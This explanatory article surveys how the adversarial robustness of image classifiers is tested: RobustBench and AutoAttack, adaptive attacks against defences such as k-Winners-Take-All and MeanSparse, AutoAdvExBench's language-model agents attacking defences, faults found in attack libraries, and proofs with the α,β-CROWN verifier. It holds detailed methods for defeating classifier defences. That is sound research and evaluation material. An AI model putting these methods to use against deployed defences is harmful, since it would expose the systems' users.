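RobustBench is a public ranking of robust image classifiers, built on AutoAttack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) created it to show which training methods work, at a time when there were thousands of papers on adversarial examples but no agreed list of results. Anyone can submit a model with a public paper describing it. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves, and they mark an entry as unverified if they don't have the trained model. They also offer many of the ranked models for download, so researchers can try a new attack on dozens of defences instead of the usual two or three.

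All the rankings of accuracy under attack assume white-box access. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, an attack may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. A separate CIFAR-10 ranking limits the Euclidean size of the whole change to 0.5. For ImageNet, whose photographs are larger, the limit is 4/255 per pixel value. RobustBench also ranks models on images with ordinary faults such as noise or blur. These rankings report average accuracy because no attacker is choosing the worst case.

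The ranking excludes defences on which standard attacks are known to be unreliable:

| RobustBench excludes | Why a standard test would mislead |
|---|---|
| Models whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, for example because they round the input | Gradient-based attacks stop working, and gradient-free ones are weaker. A substitute gradient has to suit the particular defence. |
| Models that make random choices when they classify | The answer can change from one run to the next, so robust accuracy no longer has its usual meaning. Averaging gradients helps, but not always enough. |
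| Models that solve an optimisation problem for each image they classify | Computing a gradient through that process is very expensive or very difficult, and usually requires a loss designed by hand. |

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules bias the ranking. They chose to include only defences they could test reliably, and they promised to drop a rule once someone finds a reliable standard test for the defences it excludes. They also say that defences which break the rules often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness.

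AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model meets the rules, as it did with k-Winners-Take-All. This defense keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept and make the gradient useless. Square Attack, a black-box attack, reduced the model's accuracy by over 10 points more than the white-box attacks did, which is a sign of gradient masking. When the maintainers reran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

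Because of that case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points further than the gradient-based attacks did, and RobustBench flags the entry. Since the warning depends on Square Attack succeeding, a defence that blocked both gradients and random search would not trigger it. Croce and colleagues cite an earlier paper describing a trivial defence that defeats gradient-based attacks and some black-box ones.

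If someone outside RobustBench designs an attack that lowers a ranked model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the site publishes the lower figure in a separate column headed "best known robust accuracy" and ranks the model by that figure.

### The top of the ranking in 2026

In April 2026 the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench was a very large network from a 2024 conference paper, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, it classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under attack. The leader in March 2021 scored 66.56% under attack, so the record rose by about seven points in three years and then stopped. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 models in this ranking and found none from later than 2024.

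The second-place entry, MeanSparse, published in June 2024, shows what the extra column is for. MeanSparse takes the leading network and adds an operation that reduces small variations in its internal values. The modified network had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. A later attack used APGD but computed the gradient with a smooth substitute for the added operation, a technique Athalye and colleagues had used against rounding in 2018. This lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, too low for first place.

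| Ranking | Original network | With MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

RobustBench reports the same result on CIFAR-100. In both cases the addition gained about two points under AutoAttack, and the adaptive attack removed all of that gain. Readers can easily miss the correction. Bunzel, for example, uses the AutoAttack figures and names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

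### Defences that a fixed suite overrates

MeanSparse is a mild example of the main objection to AutoAttack, that a fixed set of attacks cannot properly test a defence that works by making those attacks fail. Designers can produce such a defence unintentionally, because anyone who tries many ideas and keeps the ones that score well under AutoAttack will tend to keep some that only interfere with AutoAttack.

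Such a defence needs an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one constructed only after the defence is completely specified. If the developer then changes the defence, the tester has to reconsider the attack for the new version.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that adaptive attacks are hard to do well, even for researchers who try. They tested thirteen defences from recent leading conferences. Almost all of the defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks, which had been rare in 2017. The new attacks still reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below what its paper had claimed. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply to the first message.

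The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering whether it suited their own. Others had chosen a loss that did not measure the attack's success, so even maximizing it might not have made the model give a wrong answer. Some had combined their defence with adversarial training but generated the training examples with a weak attack, and the resulting models were less robust than those that used adversarial training alone.

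Tramèr and colleagues sorted their methods into six themes, such as attacking the whole defence at once or changing the attack's objective. The most common theme applied to seven of the thirteen defences. They concluded that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so their results don't show what share of defences in general would fail.

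Three of the thirteen also appear in Croce and Hein's results: k-Winners-Take-All, Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy and a randomised defence called ME-Net. AutoAttack showed that the robustness claimed for each was between 12 and 34 points too high, without anyone having to design an attack for that defence. It is evidently better at detecting inflated claims than at measuring how robust a defence actually is, since it still overestimated the robustness of k-Winners-Take-All by at least 11 points.

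The maintainers of RobustBench agree that adaptive attacks cannot be standardised, and add that they take a great deal of time. They argue that standard attacks are accurate enough if the ranking excludes the defences that defeat them. The outside evaluations support this for ordinary adversarial training. In 2021, further attacks on the three leading CIFAR-10 models lowered their accuracy by 0.01 to 0.06 points. The larger corrections, such as those for MeanSparse and k-Winners-Take-All, were for models that had an unusual operation inside the network but had followed the ranking's rules.

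*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) presents an attack on "dummy class" defences, which add extra classes to the network so that altered images can be safely assigned to them. AutoAttack tries to make any other class outscore the correct one, so it may stop at an extra class that does no harm. The three exclusions would not rule out these defences, because adding classes doesn't require a zero gradient, random choices or an optimisation problem.

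The reply also helps the ranking's maintainers more than it helps developers. The maintainers can exclude a classifier that compresses its input or makes random choices from RobustBench, but its developer still has to find out whether it is safe to release, and will need an adaptive attack to do so.

### Image size, budget and the cost of robustness

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021, last revised in 2024), Lorenz and colleagues question how relevant CIFAR-10 results with a budget of 8/255 are to practical applications. They call this budget unrealistically strong because simple detection algorithms and human observers could pick out nearly all the images that AutoAttack had altered under it. Other attacks succeeded about as often and were much harder to detect. Altered images also appear to become even easier to detect as resolution increases,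 so results on tiny CIFAR-10 images may not carry over to the larger images that most applications use.

The point about resolution is hard to dismiss. RobustBench has an ImageNet ranking, with half the maximum change per pixel value allowed for CIFAR-10, but Bunzel counted only 30 models in it, compared with 98 for CIFAR-10.

The point about detection is weaker because AutoAttack doesn't try to hide its changes. A detector that catches them has only faced an attacker who didn't know it was there. In 2017, Carlini and a colleague bypassed ten published detectors with attacks that took them into account. A detector is part of the defence, so a developer who relies on one needs to test it with its own adaptive attack. The RobustBench team chose budgets such as 8/255 to be small enough that the correct answer for each image should stay the same, not to make the changes invisible. They acknowledge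 that small pixel changes may not represent realistic threats and that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment.

The ranking gives each model's accuracy on unaltered images but not how well an ordinary model would do on the same images, which anyone choosing a model would want to know. Bunzel made that comparison for 186 ranked models. The robust models were less accurate than ordinary ones with the same or a similar architecture, by averages ranging from 3.5 points in the CIFAR-10 ranking with the Euclidean budget to 17.5 points in the CIFAR-100 ranking. For about half of the models, Bunzel estimated the ordinary accuracy from a related architecture. Without those models, the average gaps ranged from 4 to 14 points.

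### Automating the adaptive attack

Despite these criticisms, AutoAttack remains the usual test for image classifiers, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. Much of the later work on attacks has tried to reduce the computation the fixed suite needs or to assemble the suite automatically. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents an attack with a different objective that matches AutoAttack's estimates without repeated restarts. AutoAE, the method in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), automatically chooses the combination of attacks, which Croce and Hein had picked by hand. It can find a better combination of the same known attacks, but it cannot analyse a defence to identify which operation is blocking the gradient.

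Software can also try to detect when an adaptive attack is needed. AUTO-ART, an open-source tool by an independent researcher, screens a model for masked gradients before it runs any computationally intensive attack. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports that 92% of the configurations the tool flagged did have masked gradients. This figure measures how reliable the warnings are, but not how many models with masked gradients the tool misses, which is the more dangerous error before a release.

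A more direct approach is to have a language model write the attack. Tramèr and Carlini, who had written in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, later helped build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language models can do it. *AutoAdvExBench* includes 51 working implementations of published defences against adversarial images. Finding them took a lot of work, because most of the published code the team tried would not run after a few hours of effort. The benchmark also includes 24 defences that Google had rewritten in clean, simple code for a self-study course.

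An agent, meaning a language model that can run code and react to the results, receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a budget. It succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy by more than half. The best agent on the 51 real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of them. The table shows how many defences it got past at each of the four required steps.

| Step | Defences passed, of 51 | Usual reason for failure |
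|---|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from image to class scores | 31 | Complicated code that alters the image first |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 | An operation with no simple smooth substitute |
| Find adversarial examples with one gradient step | 13 | A gradient that exists but points nowhere useful |
| Extend the attack to many steps | 11 | Masked gradients that the agent could not repair |

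Half of the 40 failures came at the first step, before any attack began. Old software caused much of the trouble. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. A developer testing a model before release would avoid most of these problems, having working code for it already. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 clean course versions, although it did worse than the newer model on real code.

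The later failures matter more for adaptive attacks. When a defence gave a misleading gradient, the best agent never found the right repair. In one case it got around an operation with no gradient by inventing one unrelated to the model. Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues had worked out by hand what was blocking the search, which the agents could rarely do in early 2025. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so 11 of 51 is best read as a minimum for what agents can do now.

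An agent is already cheap enough to use alongside AutoAttack. The runs cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model. If the agent finds an adversarial example, the developer can check it in seconds. A model with an unusual defence still needs a person to study it if the agent finds nothing.

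## AttackBench: testing the attack code itself

A tester can pick a suitable attack and still overestimate a model's robustness, because the attack's code may be faulty or its default settings poor. There are at least six attack libraries, and two of them can offer an attack under the same name yet produce different results on the same model. AttackBench is a public benchmark that measures these differences.

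### DEEPSEC and Carlini's critique

An earlier public platform, DEEPSEC, shows the harm bad attack code can do. Ling and colleagues presented it at a leading security conference in 2019. They tested 16 attacks against 13 defences, using their own versions of many of them, and concluded that all the defences were more or less effective. Carlini (2019) called this conclusion false in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, because most of the defences had no robustness against the best attacks then known.

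The biggest problem was that Ling and colleagues made adversarial examples on an undefended network and then tested the defended networks on the same images. They described the test as white-box, but no attack used a defended network's gradients. Their results therefore measure only how well adversarial examples transfer from one network to another.

The attack code was also weak. The table compares DEEPSEC's success rates with others that Carlini obtained or cited.

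| Attack | DEEPSEC | Comparison | Where the comparison comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own code, on DEEPSEC's network |
| JSMA, which alters only a few pixels | 76% | 95% | CleverHans |
| BIM, an early multi-step form of FGSM | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier research |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier research |

The last two comparisons are weaker evidence because the earlier research may have used a different network, but chance can't explain the FGSM result. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times, it succeeded 32.7% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations higher. Ling and colleagues gave no error margins, and with that much variation between runs, many of the smaller differences between attacks could be noise.

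DEEPSEC also implemented the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues incorrectly. It trained on unaltered images as well as adversarial ones, used a small network where the method needs a large one, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. Possibly as a result, it ranked a weaker form of adversarial training above this method, contradicting earlier research.

A counting error reversed another ranking. DEEPSEC calculated each attack's success rate using only the images that had already fooled the undefended network, which were 134 out of 1,000 for an attack called LLC and all 1,000 for its multi-step version, ILLC. LLC therefore had a higher success rate than ILLC, 39% to 16.3%, although it had succeeded on only about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

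DEEPSEC rated each defence by its average over all the attacks, even those with different threat models, whereas a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. Talluri later tested ten RobustBench models against five kinds of change to the image and found that average accuracy over the five was 11.2 points higher than accuracy under the worst one.

Carlini examined only four of DEEPSEC's attacks and one of its defences, but found a significant flaw in every one. CleverHans already had correct versions that Ling and colleagues could have compared with their own. Carlini advised against using DEEPSEC to judge defences until someone had checked the rest of its code. Three years later, *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) still used DEEPSEC to argue that larger networks are more robust.

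### Running every attack on equal terms

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) made the comparison that DEEPSEC lacked. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the inventors' original code. They counted an attack separately for each library and each way of measuring the size of a change. They report 815 experiments, but the numbers they list for the two image collections add up to 650.

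AttackBench works in five stages, starting with a collection of nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Each group includes one undefended network. The defended CIFAR-10 networks include one that uses k-Winners-Take-All and one trained to be easy to verify.

In the second stage, every attack looks for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image. Attacks such as PGD work at a fixed ε, so AttackBench runs them at ten values of ε. It doubles or halves ε until it has one value at which the attack succeeds and one at which it fails, then narrows the range between them.

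AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the model's answer, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. An ordinary PGD step needs one of each, so PGD gets 1,000 steps. A limit on steps would favour attacks that use several passes per step. Once an attack reaches the limit, AttackBench gives it correct answers and zero gradients, so the code keeps running but makes no more progress. AttackBench also records the smallest change to the image that succeeded at any point in the run, because some libraries return only the last image they tried.

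Cinà and colleagues kept almost all the default settings, so the results are close to what a user would get without any tuning.

### The optimality score

The third stage compares each attack with the best result that any of them achieved. For every image, AttackBench takes the smallest successful change that any attack found, and treats these changes as the work of one imaginary best attack. It then plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. A stronger attack makes accuracy fall sooner, which leaves a smaller area under the curve. The attack's local optimality, its score on one network, is

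$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the imaginary best attack makes the model misclassify every image. The two A's are the areas under the curves between zero and ε₀. An attack that matches the best one on every image scores 1, and an attack that finds no adversarial examples scores 0.

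In an invented example, a model classifies five images correctly, and a tester runs two attacks with budgets of 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the smallest budget at which each attack succeeds.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | never | 3 |

Under attack A, accuracy is 100% for budgets below 1, 60% from 1 to 2 and 20% from 2 to 3, so the area is 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.8. The same sum gives 2.0 for attack B and 1.6 for the best of the two. Since ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 3, the scores are

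$$\xi_A = \frac{3 - 1.8}{3 - 1.6} \approx 0.86 \qquad \xi_B = \frac{3 - 2.0}{3 - 1.6} \approx 0.71$$

At a budget of 1, the attacks look equally good because each breaks two images. Their scores differ because the score covers every budget up to ε₀. Attack A still scores below 1 because attack B breaks image 3 with a smaller change.

The fourth stage averages an attack's scores over the networks to give its global optimality, so an attack can't rank highly by doing well on one network alone. The fifth stage ranks the attacks by that average, separately for each way of measuring the size of a change.

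### How far the libraries differ

With the maximum norm, FGSM, the simplest attack, got the same score in five libraries, including CleverHans, on each of the five CIFAR-10 networks. Scores for PGD differed much more between libraries. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, PGD scored 96.9% in AdvLib, a library by one of the AttackBench team, and 77.4% in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART).

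The gap was widest for Auto-PGD (APGD), the self-adjusting attack used in AutoAttack. The table gives its average score on the CIFAR-10 networks.

| How the size of a change is measured | Inventors' code | AdvLib | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes to all pixel values | 90.9% | 81% | 26% |
| Euclidean size of the whole change | 92.9% | 91% | 72% |
| Largest change to any pixel value | 97.5% | 96% | 77% |

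In a 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues attribute the 90.9% score to AdvLib, but the original paper reports it for the inventors' code. The drop to 26% applies only when the tester measures an attack by adding up the changes to all pixel values. With the maximum norm, which most robustness tests use, ART is about 20 points behind.

Cinà and colleagues traced ART's low scores to one default setting. ART starts APGD from five random points at each budget, while the other two versions start from one. The extra restarts use up the 2,000 passes before the attack has tried smaller budgets. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, so a developer who tests at a single ε with no limit on passes might not have this problem. Cinà and colleagues don't report a run of ART with one restart, which would have tested their explanation. The 26% therefore shows that ART's defaults suit this test badly, not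 necessarily that its APGD code is wrong.

The inventors' code for an attack isn't always the best version. On ImageNet with the maximum norm, the inventors' version of APGD scored 39.1%, while AdvLib's scored 97%. The inventors' version used the cross-entropy loss, and AdvLib's used the difference-of-logits-ratio loss by default.

None of the attacks scored 100%, which supports AutoAttack's approach of combining several. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers test new defences with attacks other than the usual ones. Their results give little reason to do so for the maximum norm on CIFAR-10, where the top two attacks were the targeted and untargeted forms of APGD.

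### Crashes and silent failures

Cinà and colleagues say they found five programming errors, and they describe three crashes and a missing feature:

- The original code for BB, an attack that follows the boundary between classes, crashed unless every image in the batch was already misclassified after the first step.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks crashed when an image's label equalled the number of classes. Libraries number classes from zero, so with ten classes the code was looking for a class 10 that doesn't exist.
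- Foolbox's version of FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest change, crashed when it was limiting the number of altered pixels.
- Only AdvLib let fixed-budget attacks use a different ε for each image in a batch.

A search for the smallest change needs a different ε for each image. The other libraries don't support this, which probably makes them slower. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, PGD took 261 seconds in AdvLib and 727 seconds in Foolbox, with the same number of passes.

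TorchAttacks' version of APGD failed without crashing, which made the failure harder to notice. When it received images in batches, it made a single forward pass, computed no gradient and returned. Its "success rate" on the undefended network was 5.2%, which is about the share of images that the network gets wrong anyway. When it received images one at a time, it scored about 98.5%, among the top attacks. A developer who ran it in batches could have reported a fragile model as robust.

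An attack that finds nothing should score 0 under AttackBench's formula, but its tables list scores between 56% and 71% for the broken runs. On the undefended network, that puts them above FGSM, which succeeded on almost every image. Low scores in the ranking therefore need checking against the success rates listed beside them.

It is unclear whether the libraries have fixed these faults. In December 2025, Cinà and colleagues still described the faults in the present tense, but they reported no new tests. Developers can check their installed version by running it on one of the AttackBench networks. The AttackBench team suggests on the project's website that faulty evaluations may have inflated published results. That is plausible, but the team hasn't recalculated any published robustness figure.

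### When every attack misses the same failure

The "best" attack in the formula is only the best of those tested. Suppose that in the invented example a change of 1 would break image 5, but neither attack finds it. A third attack that did find it would reduce ε₀ to 2 and the best area to 1.2. The areas for A and B would both become 1.6, and each would score

$$\frac{2 - 1.6}{2 - 1.2} = 0.5$$

Attack A drops from 86% to 50% and loses its lead over B, although neither attack has changed.

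This has probably happened with k-Winners-Take-All. AttackBench includes only gradient-based attacks, and AdvLib's APGD scored 95.8% on that network with the maximum norm. That score is likely too generous, since the gradient-free Square Attack did far better than APGD in Croce and Hein's tests. Cinà and colleagues plan to add gradient-free attacks, which would help. But attacks can still improve even on networks where gradients work. Talluri cites the Margin Decomposition attack, which did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences and isn't among the 20 attacks in AttackBench.

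Talluri's tool, AUTO-ART, released in April 2026, includes a quick score based on how well a network separates the classes internally. The score takes about a thirtieth of AutoAttack's time and ranked ten RobustBench models in nearly the same order, agreeing on about 41 of the 45 pairs. That makes it useful for screening, but agreement between the two tests doesn't show that either is accurate. If AutoAttack overrates a model, the quick score may do so too.

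The 92% accuracy of AUTO-ART's check for masked gradients also rests on a weak test. One of Talluri's tables gives it as the share detected out of 12 configurations already known to have masked gradients, rather than as a share of flagged configurations, and Talluri used those same 12 to choose a threshold for the check. The tool flags a model when two of three signals are high. Two of these signals, the size of the gradient and its sensitivity to noise, are zero for the rounding model described earlier, so the published rule would miss it.

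A verifier can expose a failure that every attack has missed, because it can prove how small a successful change could be. In the invented example, suppose a verifier proves that the best results for images 1 to 4 are the smallest changes that work, but for image 5 it can only rule out changes below 1. The smallest change that breaks image 5 is then between 1 and 3, so attack A's true score is between 50% and 86%. If the verifier instead finds a counterexample for image 5 at a budget of 1, both attacks missed it.

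Cinà and colleagues did not compare their results with verified results, although their collection includes a CIFAR-10 network designed for verification. Such a comparison would be reliable only if the verifier were correct, so developers test verifiers on problems with known answers.

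## α,β-CROWN: a public tool that proves robustness

α,β-CROWN is an open-source verifier for neural networks. The user supplies a network, a range for each input and a condition on the output, and the program tries to prove that the condition holds for every input within those ranges. A team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops the tool, which won the 2026 round of an annual competition for verifiers, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The code is public, but some problems also need a licence for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

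### Intervals and straight lines

An invented network with two inputs is small enough to verify by hand. The inputs a and b each lie between −1 and 1, and the output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$$

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Image classifiers typically contain many thousands of these units. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives y = 2, and other trials give nothing higher, but no number of trials can cover every value of a and b. In a real classifier, a and b would be pixel values that an attacker can change by up to ε, and the task would be to prove that the correct class outscores all the others.

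The method that needs the least computation records only the lowest and highest value each quantity can take. Both a + b and a − b lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This interval bound is too loose to prove the claim. For y to reach 4, b would have to be 1 in a + b and −1 in a − b, which the method allows because it treats the two ranges as independent.

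Linear relaxation keeps b in the calculation by writing each bound as a formula in the inputs. ReLU's graph has a corner at zero, so the verifier replaces it with a straight line that lies above the graph. If the ReLU's input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the line is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

With l = −2 and u = 2, this comes to z/2 + 1. Using it for both ReLUs gives

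$$y \le \left(\frac{a+b}{2}+1\right) + \left(\frac{a-b}{2}+1\right) = a + 2 \le 3$$

Now b cancels out and the bound falls from 4 to 3, which is still above 2.5. The remaining error comes from ReLUs whose input could be either positive or negative. If the sign of the input z is known, the ReLU equals z or zero and needs no relaxation.

CROWN, the method that gave the tool its name, applies this idea to networks with many layers. It works backwards from the output, replacing each undecided ReLU with a line until only the inputs remain. Another group proposed a mathematically equivalent method, DeepPoly, at about the same time, as *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) notes.

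### Choosing the best line: α

To compute an upper bound on y, the verifier needs a line above each ReLU's graph. It needs a line below the graph instead if the network subtracts the ReLU's output, or if the verifier is computing a lower bound. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below the graph, because ReLU(z) is never less than αz.

The choice of α makes no difference to the bound y ≤ 3, but it can decide other proofs. Suppose the output is w = ReLU(a + b) − (a + b)/2, and the task is to prove that w is at least −0.1. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line gives

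$$w \ge \left(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(a+b)$$

Since a + b can be anything from −2 to 2, both α = 0 and α = 1 give a lower bound of −1, which is no better than the bound from intervals. Setting α to ½ gives a bound of 0 and completes the proof.

A large network has many undecided ReLUs, and the tool adjusts their α values together by gradient ascent, improving the bound a little at each step. If the search gets stuck before reaching the best values, the bound is looser than it could be but still true, so the tool understates the model's robustness. A PGD attack also follows gradients, but when it gets stuck, the model looks more robust than it is.

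### Splitting the problem: branch and bound, and β

No choice of α helps with y ≤ 2.5, so the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the region of possible inputs into parts, calculates a bound for each, and splits again wherever the bound is too loose. The verifier can split on the sign of an undecided ReLU's input, which makes that ReLU linear in each part.

Where a + b is negative or zero, ReLU(a + b) is zero. That leaves y = ReLU(a − b), which is at most 2, so this part is done. Where a + b is positive or zero, ReLU(a + b) is just a + b, and only the other ReLU needs a line:

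$$y \le (a+b) + \left(\frac{a-b}{2}+1\right) = 1.5a + 0.5b + 1 \le 3$$

The verifier therefore splits this part again, on the sign of a − b. The table lists every step.

| Part of the region | What y equals there | Upper bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b) | 3 | Split on a + b |
| a + b ≤ 0 | ReLU(a − b) | 2 | Proved |
| a + b ≥ 0 | a + b + ReLU(a − b) | 3 | Split on a − b |
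| a + b ≥ 0 and a − b ≤ 0 | a + b | 2 | Proved |
| a + b ≥ 0 and a − b ≥ 0 | 2a | 2 | Proved |

The three proved parts cover all the inputs, so y ≤ 2.5 everywhere. If the claim had been y ≤ 1.5, the last row would have led to a counterexample, because 2a reaches 2 at a = 1 and b = 0.

The tool can also split the input ranges. Cutting the range of input a at 0 and 0.5 gives three boxes in which linear relaxation alone proves bounds of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, because narrower ranges bring the lines closer to the ReLU. This works well when there are few inputs, but is less practical for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072.

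In the worked proof, each split served only to replace a ReLU with zero or with its input. It also rules out part of the region, and the verifier can use that to tighten the bound. Suppose another network's output reduces to a + 2b in the part where a + b ≤ 0. Over the full ranges of a and b, a + 2b can reach 3. But since a + b is never positive in this part, subtracting any non-negative multiple β of it can only raise the total:

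$$a + 2b \le a + 2b - \beta(a+b)$$

With β = 1, the right-hand side is b, so the bound falls from 3 to 1. Every non-negative β gives a true bound, so the tool can use gradient steps to search for good values of β, as it does for α. The tool can therefore include the splits in the same fast calculation on a graphics processor. It can work on tens of thousands of parts at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

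That speed matters because each undecided ReLU can double the number of parts, so a hundred could give 2¹⁰⁰ parts, or about 10³⁰. In practice, good bounds settle many parts before the verifier has split every ReLU.

### Cutting planes

The line above each ReLU bounds that ReLU separately, so together the lines allow combinations of outputs that the real network can't produce. At a = 1 and b = 0, for example, they allow both ReLUs to output 1.5, though each really outputs 1. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that excludes some of these combinations but still holds for the real network.

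For the invented network, y ≤ a + 1 is a valid cutting plane. At the four corners of the region, y equals a + 1, and because a sum of ReLUs never curves downwards, y can't rise above that plane in between. Since a is at most 1, the inequality gives y ≤ 2, which proves the claim without splitting.

Cuts are harder to find in large networks, where nobody can check the corners one by one, and each added inequality makes the bound slower to compute. α,β-CROWN handles cuts through its GCP-CROWN extension. In 2025 the team added Clip-and-Verify, which discards the regions it has already proved within an unfinished part. The developers report in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that this reduced the running time by more than half in one control problem.

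### Results on six image classifiers

For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a method that makes networks easier to verify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers, and the wide version has more units in each layer. TinyImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that the tool settled every image that didn't time out.

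| Images and budget | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
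| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% to 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

Of the 60,000 properties, 2,994 timed out. Running just those one after another would take about 35 days and produce no answers. Kaulen argues that verification is becoming a major obstacle to progress on robust networks, because better training has limited value if nobody can prove the results in a reasonable time.

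The two wide networks for CIFAR-10 support his argument to different degrees. With a budget of 2/255, the wide CNN-7 has a certified accuracy almost six points below the ordinary one, but verification also timed out more than twice as often, so the wide network could still be the more robust of the two. With a budget of 8/255, very few images timed out and the true figures are known to within about 1.3 points, so the low certified accuracy reflects the networks themselves rather than unfinished verification.

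The networks with proven robustness also have much lower ordinary accuracy. The CNN-7 for 8/255 classifies 57.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the RobustBench leader. The leader's 73.71% accuracy under attack at the same budget is about twice the proven figure for CNN-7, but it is only an upper bound on the leader's true robust accuracy.

### How large a network can be

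Most of the networks in the competition are small by the standards of deployed AI. The competition's two vision transformers, image classifiers built on the same design as language models, have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, has about a billion, more than 10,000 times as many. The α,β-CROWN team made the vision transformers shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

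The difficulty of verification depends on how much the input can change, as well as on parameter count. The competition also includes VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the properties to be verified let the attacker change only one pixel. When the change is small, most ReLU inputs have a known sign, and those ReLUs need no relaxation. In the invented network, if a stayed between 0.5 and 1 and b between −0.2 and 0.2, both ReLU inputs would always be positive and the bound would be exact immediately.

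Language models pose a different difficulty because their attention layers, which decide how much weight each word gives to the others, multiply varying quantities together, and straight lines approximate such products poorly. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that the word receiving the most attention stays the same under small changes. They tested the second layer of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Plain CROWN, which uses linear bounds without the splitting that α,β-CROWN adds, succeeded in 0.2% of cases, and simple intervals succeeded in 26.9%. Their method, which keeps the products exact, succeeded in 47.9%.

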